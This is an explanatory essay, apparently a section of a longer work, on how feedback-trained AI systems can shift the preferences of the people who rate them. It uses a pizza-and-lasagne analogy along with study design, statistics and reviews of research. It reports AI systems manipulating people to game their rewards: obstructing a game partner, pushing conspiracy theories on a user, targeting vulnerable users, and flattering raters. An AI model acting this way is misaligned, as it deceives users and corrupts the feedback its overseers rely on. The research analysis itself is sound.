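Hofstätter presumed that someone who had grown content with lasagne would still choose pizza if they could. A team can check this by keeping pizza from some labellers, showing it to others, and then offering it to everyone:

1. Decide which outcome may be missing. In a chatbot project it might be an answer that begins by asking what the user meant, which a human writer can supply if the model never does.
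2. Record all the dinners in advance. If each group's labels trained a separate system, the groups would soon be judging different cooks.
3. Assign each labeller to a group at random. The wide group compares lasagne, toast and well-made pizza. The narrow group compares lasagne, toast and soup. The soup gives both groups the same variety, so that the narrow group doesn't simply get bored sooner.
4. Every week, show both groups the anchor pair, using the same recordings of lasagne and toast each time. Swap the sides at random.
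5. At the end, offer everyone the probe pairs. Start with a promise of pizza tonight against a finished lasagne. Then offer a finished pizza against that lasagne, and a superb lasagne against an ordinary one. The promise has to come first, because a good pizza on the screen is evidence that the system can make one.
6. Ask everyone whether the ordinary lasagne is good enough.

The team decides at random who sees pizza, so both groups should like it about equally at the start. If the team is worried about a dish that the system always ruins, a third group can see burnt pizza instead of soup. To find out whether an effect lasts, the team can wait two weeks before showing the probe pairs to half of each group. The people tested later can't be the same ones tested at the start, because anyone who has answered the probe pairs has seen a good pizza.

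### Reading the results

The table shows how the narrow group's answers should differ from the wide group's under each of the four explanations for settling for lasagne. As before, people "sort" if they only divide dinners into good enough and not good enough.

| Narrow group's answers | Pizza was missing | They doubt the system | Their standard dropped | They like pizza less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
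| Choose the promised pizza less often | No | Yes | Only if they sort | Yes |
| Choose the finished pizza less often | No | No | Only if they sort | Yes |
| Choose the superb lasagne less often | No | No | Only if they sort | No |
| Call the ordinary lasagne good more often | No | No | Yes | No |

Every column is different, but some explanations are still hard to tell apart. People whose standards have dropped but who still weigh up each dinner give the same comparisons as people for whom pizza was only missing. A team can't separate these two explanations without asking whether the lasagne is good enough.

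When people can't inspect a dinner properly, doubt about its quality looks like a change of taste. A pizza that looks perfect on video may have a burnt base, and someone who has watched twenty pizzas burn may well suspect that this one is burnt too. Letting people eat the pizza would remove the doubt, but it might also restore a liking for pizza that they had lost.

A fall in pizza's utility also gives the same answers as an equal rise in the utilities of lasagne and toast, which familiarity might cause. The team can tell which has happened by asking both groups to choose between pizza and a dish that neither has seen, such as curry. If pizza has lost value, people should choose it less often over curry as well.

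A group average can hide differences between people. If the narrow group chooses pizza 63% of the time, everyone's preference may have weakened, or half the group may still choose it 88% of the time while the other half has fallen to 38%. The team would need several answers from each person to find out which.

### Why not ask about pizza at the start?

If the narrow group chooses pizza less often than the wide group, either the narrow group has lost some of its taste for pizza or the wide group has gained some. Measuring preferences at the start would show which happened.

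The measurement would spoil the narrow condition. To find out whether people prefer a good pizza to lasagne, the team has to show them a good pizza, which the narrow set is supposed to leave out. The people would then know that the system can make one. They might also repeat their answer at the end to be consistent.

The Solomon four-group design, which the psychologist Richard Solomon published in 1949, deals with this by asking only half the people beforehand. The percentages below are invented to show how it works.

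| Asked at the start? | Set they then saw | Chose pizza at the start | Chose pizza at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrow | 88% | 85% |
| Yes | Wide | 88% | 88% |
| No | Narrow | Not measured | 73% |
| No | Wide | Not measured | 88% |

The team also chose at random whom to ask early, so 88% is a good estimate of everyone's starting preference. Among the people it didn't ask, the wide group is still at 88% and the narrow group is at 73%, so the narrow group has lost some of its taste for pizza and the wide group hasn't gained any. Narrowing lowered the figure by 15 percentage points among people who hadn't answered the early question, but by only 3 among those who had. A team that asked everyone at the start would have concluded that narrowing was almost harmless.

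This design needs about four times as many people as a simple comparison of two groups. It has four groups instead of two, and each must be about twice as large to measure the difference between two differences as precisely as a single difference. An alternative that needs fewer people is to question a separate random sample at the start and leave those people out of the rest of the study. Their answers show everyone's starting preferences, so the team doesn't have to show the narrow group any pizzas.

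### How many people the test needs

The usual aim is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the team has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. When comparing two percentages, the number of answers needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing pizza in the wide and narrow groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. The wide group's gap in utility between pizza and lasagne is 2, so p₁ is 0.881.

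| Gap in the narrow group | Chance of choosing pizza | Independent answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 82% | About 500 |
| 1 | 73% | About 105 |
| −0.5 | 38% | About 11 |

(The calculation uses unrounded probabilities, and the formula is only a rough guide for very small groups.)

Small shifts take many answers to detect because the required n is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. With 105 answers per group, the team would detect a fall to 82% only about a quarter of the time. If a study of that size finds no shift, it has mostly ruled out large ones.

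The answers have to be independent, which in practice means one answer each from 105 people per group. Asking eleven people about ten times each would not work, because people differ in how much they like pizza. Someone who loves it will pick it every time, so their tenth answer adds little information about the group.

The Kish design effect, a standard correction, puts a number on this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply it to labellers who share working conditions, and it works equally well for several answers from one person:

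design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. If ρ is 0.5, ten answers from one person have a design effect of 5.5, so they count as 1.8 independent answers, and a thousand would count as about two. With ten answers each, the team would need 58 people per group, or 580 answers, to match 105 independent ones.

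The same applies to people who work together. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 labellers working in clusters of 200, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent labellers. The team should therefore randomly assign people within each office to the narrow or wide set. If one office judged the narrow set and another judged the wide set, any difference between the offices could be mistaken for an effect of narrowing.

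### How much people change their answers anyway

People change their answers even when nothing has been hidden from them. In *Moral Change or Noise* (AAAI 2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, the extra years of life a transplant would bring, and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions. According to the extended version (2025), each session lasted about 22 minutes, and sessions were about 45 hours apart.

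Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. The software shuffled the order of the features and swapped which side each patient appeared on so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated pairs. The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

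This measure understates how much people waver, because a person's "usual" answer is whichever one they gave more often. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would differ from their usual answer only about 34% of the time, instead of 50%.

Variation of this size doesn't require a change of preference. Even with fixed utilities, the person in the cooking example picks lasagne over their usual pizza 12% of the time. If a team asked that person once in January and once in March, the two answers would differ 21% of the time. One labeller's switch from pizza to lasagne is therefore very weak evidence of a preference shift.

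The direction of the switches is more informative. If preferences are fixed, about 11% of people should switch from pizza to lasagne and another 11% from lasagne to pizza. If the chance of choosing pizza falls to 73%, about 24% should switch to lasagne and only 9% to pizza.

Some of the changes in the kidney study seem to have been more than noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the person's two models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the change only if people had worked something out, but they couldn't tell from the choices alone which had happened.

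They also tested how well AI models could predict the choices. They split participants at the median on two measures, how steady a person's answers were and how well the person's session models agreed. Models trained on an individual's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because people who answer the same question in different ways are harder to predict.

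In a further test, the error rate for people who were unstable on both measures rose with the number of choices they had made since the training data ended. This trend was significant for models trained on the first, third or fourth session, and narrowly missed significance for the second (p = 0.06). This result is more worrying for labelling projects, because it means a reward model can go out of date within days, even when people see a full range of options. But choosing between kidney patients is a hard and unfamiliar moral problem, and people's preferences may well be more stable for everyday choices, such as what to have for dinner.

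Of the 1,410 people who took part in the study, only 132 completed all five sessions and passed every attention check. At that rate, a team that wanted to end with 105 people per group would have to recruit over 1,100 per group, though paid staff would probably stay longer. The team should also compare how many people leave each group, because the labellers who miss pizza most may be the first to quit.

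### When an answer is not a preference

Some answers may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should check for this before they decide how to combine people's labels. They distinguish four kinds of response:

| Response | What is behind it | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because someone asked | Exclude it or give it less weight |
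| Constructed preference | The person makes up a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask better questions and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task went wrong, for example because the person misread it | Fix the task or screen the labellers |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though it may not be fully formed | Train on it |

Three main checks have been proposed. A temporal check repeats an item later, and changed answers suggest a non-attitude. A framing check rewords the question, and changed answers suggest a constructed preference. An order check swaps the positions of the two options to catch people who are not reading carefully. None of these checks would detect that two people consistently understand "helpful" in different ways.

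For the temporal check, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. This is cheap, adding $250 to a $5,000 budget in their example. They also suggest that someone who gives the same answer only about half the time probably has no real preference, but this rule would wrongly flag people who do have one. Someone who chooses lasagne over toast 73% of the time gives the same answer twice only 61% of the time. With the 15–20 repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend as a minimum, a team can't reliably distinguish 61% from 50%.

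Ghafouri and colleagues ran a temporal check on PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

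These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings, because the researchers left out everyone who had been consistent. They classified cases partly by whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content, so it is not surprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes.

### Similar prompts are not identical ones

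The framing check used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three to be equivalent. In 16.7% of the comparisons within those three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another such request.

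The two reactor prompts may not have been equivalent. Their average ratings were 80 and 65, while the averages within each of the other two pairs differed by about a point or less. The wording of one may have sounded more alarming, or people may have seen a real difference between the requests. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two of them. Some prompts in the dataset may therefore look alike even though the model wrote them to differ in harm.

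The most striking claim from Ghafouri and colleagues has a similar problem. They report that leaving out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Here they measured inconsistency with a ratio:

inconsistency = (variance of a person's ratings within a theme) / (variance expected if the prompts were grouped at random)

A theme is a topic such as privacy or self-harm, and the ratings within it are for *different* prompts. Suppose someone rates three good pizzas at 90, three burnt ones at 10, three lasagnes at 60 and three slices of toast at 40. Their ratio for the pizza theme is about 2.1, which Ghafouri and colleagues would interpret as pronounced instability, even though the person only rated the burnt pizzas lower than the good ones.

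The 18.6% figure is hard to trace. In the paper's simulation, groups of five raters decided each prompt by majority. Using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11 (7%). The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, which may be where the figure comes from, but a team would never apply both filters at once. Some verdicts would probably flip with a random half of the raters too, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

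Ghafouri and colleagues also write that filtering shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. That figure is the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves, so dropping the less consistent half would shift the overall average by only about half as much. The results are good evidence that a project's conclusions can depend on whose ratings it keeps, but not that a fifth of harm verdicts are based on answers that don't reflect a preference.

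For the pizza test, the anchor pair should therefore be the same two recordings every time, not two similar dinners. The team also shouldn't remove inconsistent people before comparing the groups. Someone whose taste has changed will give different answers in January and March, so a consistency filter could remove the people the test is meant to find. It is safer to judge carelessness from pairs shown twice in one session, as in the kidney study, and to apply the same rule to both groups.

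### Tired and distressed labellers

Answers can also depend on how the labeller is feeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call a sustained change in how a labeller feels a *rater state shift*. When the change affects the recorded labels, they call it a *rater state confound*. They are mainly concerned about people who label distressing material for long periods. They suggest that these people may come to prefer chatbot answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

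If a fraction f of the labels come from people in such a state, and the state changes their probability of choosing an answer by δ, the overall probability changes by f × δ. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove this bias. A reward model fitted to these labels scores the favoured answer about 0.12 higher than the other. Training can then magnify the effect, and with a KL penalty of λ = 0.1, the odds of the favoured answer more than triple.

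This is so far only a hypothesis with an audit plan. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have tested none of their five predictions on real labellers. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers. Their most direct prediction is that the preference for unconditional support grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it would require records that only the companies have.

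The researchers have also planned a pilot study that would use 200 prompts to compare three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, from successive stages of training. It would show whether their measures of emotional style are reliable but, as they acknowledge, not whether any labeller's state had caused the style.

Tiredness could still distort the pizza test. If a fifth of the narrow group's answers are random clicks, the group chooses pizza about 80% of the time, close to the 82% that a real fall in the gap to 1.5 would produce. The team can use the anchor pair to tell the two causes apart, but the random clicks would lower lasagne's share against toast only from 73% to 68%, and the team would need about 1,500 independent answers per group to detect such a small drop reliably.

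An easier anchor pair works much better. If a good lasagne is worth 1 and a burnt one −3, attentive people choose the good one 98% of the time. If a fifth of the answers are random, this falls to 89%. About 100 independent answers per group are enough to detect the difference.

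## Keeping the system from shaping the preferences it learns

The pizza test uses dinners recorded in advance, so no system's reward depends on how the labellers change. In an ordinary project, the system keeps training while labellers judge it. If its behaviour makes them easier to please, its scores may rise even if its cooking doesn't improve.

### When an easier person means a higher score

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates this with *Overcooked*, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. A soup takes three onions and one plate, and earns 25 points. The human player also gets θ for every onion they put in a pot and 1 − θ for every plate they deliver, where θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much they prefer onions. A human who makes a soup alone gets 25 + 1 = 26 if they only like plates, and 25 + 3 = 28 if they only like onions. Doing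 a task makes the human like it more: each onion moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate halves it. A robot partner that maximises the human's enjoyment can therefore gain by standing in front of the plates until the human gives up and fetches onions.

The hypothetical example meets all three conditions for such a gain: the robot's behaviour changes what the human likes, the changed human supplies the later rewards, and training credits those rewards to the earlier blocking. If any condition is missing, training gives the robot no incentive to make the human easier to please.

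The usual ranking loop mostly doesn't reward a system for changing a household's standard. The learning algorithm scores each dinner on the current reward model, so a burnt pizza gets a low score even if it makes next month's lasagne look better. But a company can reward such changes unintentionally. Suppose it lends two cooking systems to two households for three months and keeps the one with the better ratings. One system makes only lasagne. Its household's standard falls to 0.5, and they call 62% of their dinners good. The other system alternates good pizza with lasagne. Its household's standard stays at 2, and they call 73% of the pizzas and 27% of the lasagnes good, or 50% of dinners overall. The company keeps the lasagne system, although its dinners are worth 1 on average and the other system's are worth 2.

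Nobody planned this, and neither system needs to represent what a household is. The company's selection *favours* narrowing because systems that narrow what people see get better ratings, so the company keeps them. Narrowing is *accidental* if the person's reaction plays no part in it, as when a system rarely makes pizza because its starting policy rarely did. Influence is *deliberate* if the system predicts how the person will change and acts on that prediction.

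To check for accidental narrowing, a designer can replace the human with a simulated rater whose utilities and standards never change. Any narrowing that remains is accidental. Deliberate influence is harder to establish, but one sign is that the system's behaviour depends on how easily a particular person can be swayed. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, a pattern that would barely show in an average over all users.

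Researchers disagree about what counts as an incentive to influence a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses a broad definition, under which an objective creates such an incentive if every policy that maximises it changes how the person's judgements would otherwise have developed, even as a side effect. Under a narrower definition, from earlier work on agents' incentives, the incentive exists if the system could get a different reward by also being able to set the person's judgements directly. The broad definition is more useful for protecting the person, since even a side effect changes their preferences, while the narrow one is more useful for finding the cause of the change.

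### Ranking dinners or talking about them

Hofstätter worries less about ranking than about assistance games because he expects the danger to grow with the complexity of the interaction. For example, a system that can comment on how healthy or popular a dish is may persuade someone to order toast instead of a cake, which it would otherwise have to learn to bake.

Conversation does provide extra ways to influence people. In an experiment reported in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), AI messages were most effective at changing people's beliefs when they were detailed and moderately confident in tone. A plate of lasagne has no tone. (The experiment measured beliefs, though, so it doesn't show that a confident remark would change anyone's taste.)

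The argument assumes that the system doesn't also choose which dinners the person ranks. In Christiano and colleagues' work, a separate procedure chose the pairs for the information they would provide, and nothing rewarded it for the answers. Suppose a designer instead trains the selection procedure to raise the system's score on the reward model. The system can't make a good pizza, but a caterer's pizza is among the dinners available. Whether the procedure gains by hiding that pizza depends on where the designer sets the zero of the reward scale:

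| Zero of the scale | Lasagne's score if pizza is hidden | Lasagne's score if pizza is shown |
|---|---|---|
| Toast | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the labelled dishes | 0.5 | −0.33 |

If toast is set to zero, hiding the pizza doesn't raise the system's score. If the average is set to zero instead, as a weak penalty on large scores tends to do, showing the pizza raises the average and lowers lasagne's score, so the procedure would learn to hide the pizza. If the system *could* make a good pizza, showing it would raise the system's score under either convention, to 3 with toast at zero or 1.67 with the average at zero. A selection procedure trained this way is therefore rewarded for hiding only the things its own system does badly, and the person would need to see those things to know what they were missing.

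Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see online, already combine selection with training on people's responses. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which these systems narrowed what users saw and chose without making them more satisfied overall. A recent experiment suggests that selection can also change opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. People who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to find the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

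Researchers had earlier switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms and found no political effects. The X experiment offers a possible explanation. According to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm after the experimenters switched it off, so its effects continued. In the kitchen example, a person who had stopped buying pizza ingredients during a month of lasagne might likewise keep eating lasagne after getting a better cook.

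The X results don't carry over directly to ranked dinners, because posts, unlike dinners, contain arguments. Gauthier and colleagues also found that opinions on current issues moved, but they detected no effect on which party people identified with. The experiment shows that a system can influence people by choosing what they see, without conversing with them, but it doesn't show that the algorithm gained anything from the change in opinion. Hofstätter's argument is strongest when people rank finished episodes selected by something other than the trained system.

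### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* extends it to a Dynamic Reward MDP, in which the reward function can change too:

M = (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

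S is the set of states and A the set of actions. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in, and each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ. T gives the probability of the next state *and* the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. The system can therefore change how the person will judge its later actions.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. His reward for each action depends on his current state:

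| Bob's current state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts H times. *Real-time reward* scores each action as Bob judges it at the time. Always showing him the theories then earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, a total of 100H − 200. Always doing nothing earns 10H, so showing the theories earns more whenever H is at least 3. Over ten steps, showing the theories earns 800 and doing nothing earns 100, although Bob in his natural state would value those ten steps of theories at −1,000.

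The designer could instead judge every step by Bob's preferences at the first step (*initial reward*). If he starts in his natural state, the best policy is now to leave him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the designer asked him, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he recovered, the system would turn him back into one. The paper calls this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again from time to time doesn't necessarily help, because a locked-in Bob will ask to stay that way.

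A kitchen system can lock in a preference in the same way. If the designer fits the reward model during a month when pizza is worth only 0.5 to the person, the system will cook lasagne from then on. If their taste for pizza recovers to 3, every lasagne dinner is worth 2 less to them than pizza would be. In the *Overcooked* example, if the human starts out liking only plates, a robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to keep them away from the onions, because handling one would make them like onions more.

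The ranking loop's objective is not obvious. It looks like initial reward while a system trains on a frozen reward model, but the paper classes most RLHF under a third objective, *final reward*, because people label an episode after watching it. Under final reward, the person at the end judges everything that came before, so influencing that person can increase reward even over a single step. If watching an episode made Bob a conspiracy theorist, he would label it as a conspiracy theorist. Clips of dinners seem unlikely to change the people who label them much, but a chatbot can flatter the person who is about to judge its answer.

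Bob's preferences may not have shifted. A cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so a person who has watched twenty pizzas burn is in a new cognitive state even if they like pizza as much as ever. According to the paper, a change of belief alone shouldn't normally count as a change of reward, but beliefs are included because existing reward-learning methods can't reliably separate them from preferences. If Bob always wanted the truth and now has false beliefs about what it is, a designer could try correcting those beliefs before deciding whether to obey the earlier or the later Bob.

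### A shorter horizon

The simplest remedy is to shorten the horizon, which is the number of steps over which training adds up reward. With a horizon of one or two steps, a system that maximises real-time reward doesn't influence Bob. The system can't learn any form of influence that takes longer than the horizon, and it has less time to make up the reward it loses by exerting influence that fits within it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proves a partial converse for simple cases with two reward functions, where the change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a long enough horizon always makes influence worthwhile.

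But a short horizon can also favour influence by hiding its later harm. Clickbait earns more clicks at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A recommender with a one-step horizon always chooses clickbait. One with a longer horizon learns to avoid it until the final step, when there are no later clicks to lose. The paper notes that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

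In the kitchen example, grading a system only on tonight's dinner removes its incentive to burn a pizza so that the person will expect less next month. As we saw, it also removes the incentive to practise making pizza. Shortening each system's horizon would also do nothing about the company with two households, because the company's choice would still cover three months.

### Penalising the shift

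Another remedy is to predict how a system would change people and subtract something from its reward if the change looks suspicious. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed this approach. It works as follows:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what they chose.
2. Fit a model that predicts each person's next preferences from their history, using an assumed rule that links preferences to choices.
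3. Use the model to simulate how people's preferences would develop under a new recommender.
4. Compare this with a development that seems safe, and train the recommender to stay close to it.

They used two "safe" developments. In one, people keep their initial preferences. In the other, preferences change as they would under a recommender that makes random suggestions, which Carroll and colleagues call *natural preference shifts*. The recommender then maximises

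value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under natural preferences

where "value" is how well the items a person chose match the preferences in question. An item that suits only the tastes the recommender has created does well on the first term and badly on the other two.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose tastes are points on a circle. In some regions of the circle, users choose the best-matching item more reliably, so a recommender that moves users there gets more engagement. Users also drift towards tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy, much as Elster's fox does. The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated runs. The myopic recommender considers only the next choice.

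| Preferences used to value the choices | Myopic, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender gets the most engagement as measured by users' current preferences, but leaves them with items they would originally have found worthless. The myopic recommender causes a milder version of the same shift. With the penalty, users' preferences stay much closer to where they began. The sum was expected to rise because the recommender was trained on it, but the separate rows show that its behaviour also changed. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is 30%, which might matter to a company that sells advertising.

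These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users' preferences change. When the recommender trained on a model learned from 7,500 recorded sequences of ten choices, the true sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but scored the unpenalised one at 7.17, more than twice its true value. This error is worrying because it makes the harmful recommender look better than it is. Carroll and colleagues also point out that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real people change in more complicated ways.

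The random baseline has another problem when the system cooks. A random recommender can suggest anything in the catalogue, and every item is already finished to a professional standard. A random cooking policy makes a decent pizza once in a thousand dinners, so a person whose preferences develop under it will hardly have seen one. If people like pizza less when they rarely get it, the penalty would treat that loss as natural. A better baseline would serve random finished dinners from competent cooks, but the designer would then need data on how people's tastes develop when they eat those dinners.

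### The exotic recipe

A penalty on all unusual shifts also blocks the ones people would welcome. One example is Hofstätter's exotic recipe, which a doubtful person ends up loving. Suppose they expect the dish to be worth −1 and then discover that it is worth 3. Under the baseline policy they would never have tried it, so their natural preferences still put it at −1. Compare this with a system that uses flattery and health claims to raise the value of toast from 0 to 2.5:

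| Dinner | Current value | Initial value | Natural value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasagne | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Toast, after the campaign | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Exotic dish, after a taste | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The penalty stops the toast campaign, because lasagne now scores higher. But it also stops the system from cooking the exotic dish, and by a wider margin. The system would serve that dish only if it were worth more than 5 to the person. The penalty depends on the size of the change in preference, not the reason for it, so the more wrong someone was about a dish, the larger the penalty for correcting them.

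Hofstätter suggests that a human could review the predicted shift instead. The reviewer would see only the outcome, for instance that a year of a certain feed would give someone extremist views, without having to consume the feed. In the kitchen, the reviewer might read that the person will go from choosing pizza over lasagne 88% of the time to 38%. The reviewer could reject that change and still approve the exotic recipe.

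Hofstätter acknowledges that for complex topics this may need better ways of inspecting such a model than we have. Review also takes time. The delay may matter little if the system cooks a batch of dinners and waits for labels anyway, but it would make review impractical in an assistance game, where the person and the system respond to each other constantly. The reviewer also relies on the model for information, so if the model underestimates the harm, as it did for the unpenalised recommender, even a careful reviewer will approve things they shouldn't. Finally, a report would show the same fall to 38% whether the person has lost their taste for pizza or suspects that the base is burnt, so it should also predict their answers to probe pairs that distinguish the two.

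### The earlier self or the later one

A reviewer still has to decide whose judgement counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight answers and finds a serious problem with each. Two further examples show why. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her, but once it has nudged her into exercising, she is glad and wants more nudges. Derek, in a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has always wanted to be a poet and needs only some encouragement from his AI assistant, but he will hate being a poet if he becomes one.

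| Whose judgement counts | Show Bob the theories, or nudge Diana? | Encourage Derek? |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Yes | No |
| The person at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| The person at the start | No | Yes |
| The person they would have become without the system | No | Yes |
| Every possible version of the person | No | No |

(Bob starts in his natural state and Diana starts out tired, and there are at least three steps.)

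Bob and Diana share a column because their rewards are identical. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, but no rule based only on these rewards can do both. The paper concludes that the right answer may depend on factors not included in the rewards. One of these is surely how the person came to change, since Diana's later self has found out what exercise feels like, while Bob's has been misled.

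The last row is the paper's own proposal. The system may act only if every version of the person would find its policy at least as good as having no system. This prevents the system from benefiting one version of the person at the expense of an earlier or later one, but in many situations it also prevents the system from acting. It would probably rule out the exotic recipe too, if the doubtful self would rather go without the system than eat the dish.

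The strongest reason to defer to the earlier self is that the system hasn't yet had a chance to influence it. If the later self's preferences always decided, a system could justify any change by making it thorough enough. The reason to defer to the later self is experience, since only someone who has eaten the exotic dish knows how it tastes. For dinner, these reasons conflict less than they do in the table. The designer can ask the person in advance whether they are willing to try unfamiliar dishes, then let the later self judge the ones it has tasted. This gives no authority to a later self that has seen only burnt pizza. It works less well for Derek, because he can't try out a poet's life in an evening.

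Philosophers have also proposed deferring to an ideal self who knows all the facts and thinks calmly about them. The paper expresses doubt that anyone could get labels from such a person. Its outlook is still fairly optimistic, because people who haven't settled the theory still manage to help friends who change their minds.

### What happens to real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on its users' reactions. Users can attach a heart to an answer, and do so for about one answer in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Compared with the version that gave hearts no weight, a small weight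 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%.

The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone in the chatbot's replies. With too much weight on hearts, it also learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and its helpfulness scores fell. This is clear evidence that training on users' feedback changes a system's behaviour and gets more of that feedback. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the training changed the users. The extra hearts could come from people who had always liked a warm tone, or from people who had learned to expect one.

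Other evidence suggests that such training could reward influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over value judgements to the chatbot or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of rated conversations, users gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also didn't reliably discourage such responses.

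The thumbs-up may mean that people like being misled, or that people who want firm advice are pleased to get it. Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and others who regretted sending messages the chatbot wrote. They found no confirmed case of a user whose value judgements had been distorted. However, their method could only detect one if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, which someone whose preferences have adapted would be the least likely to do.

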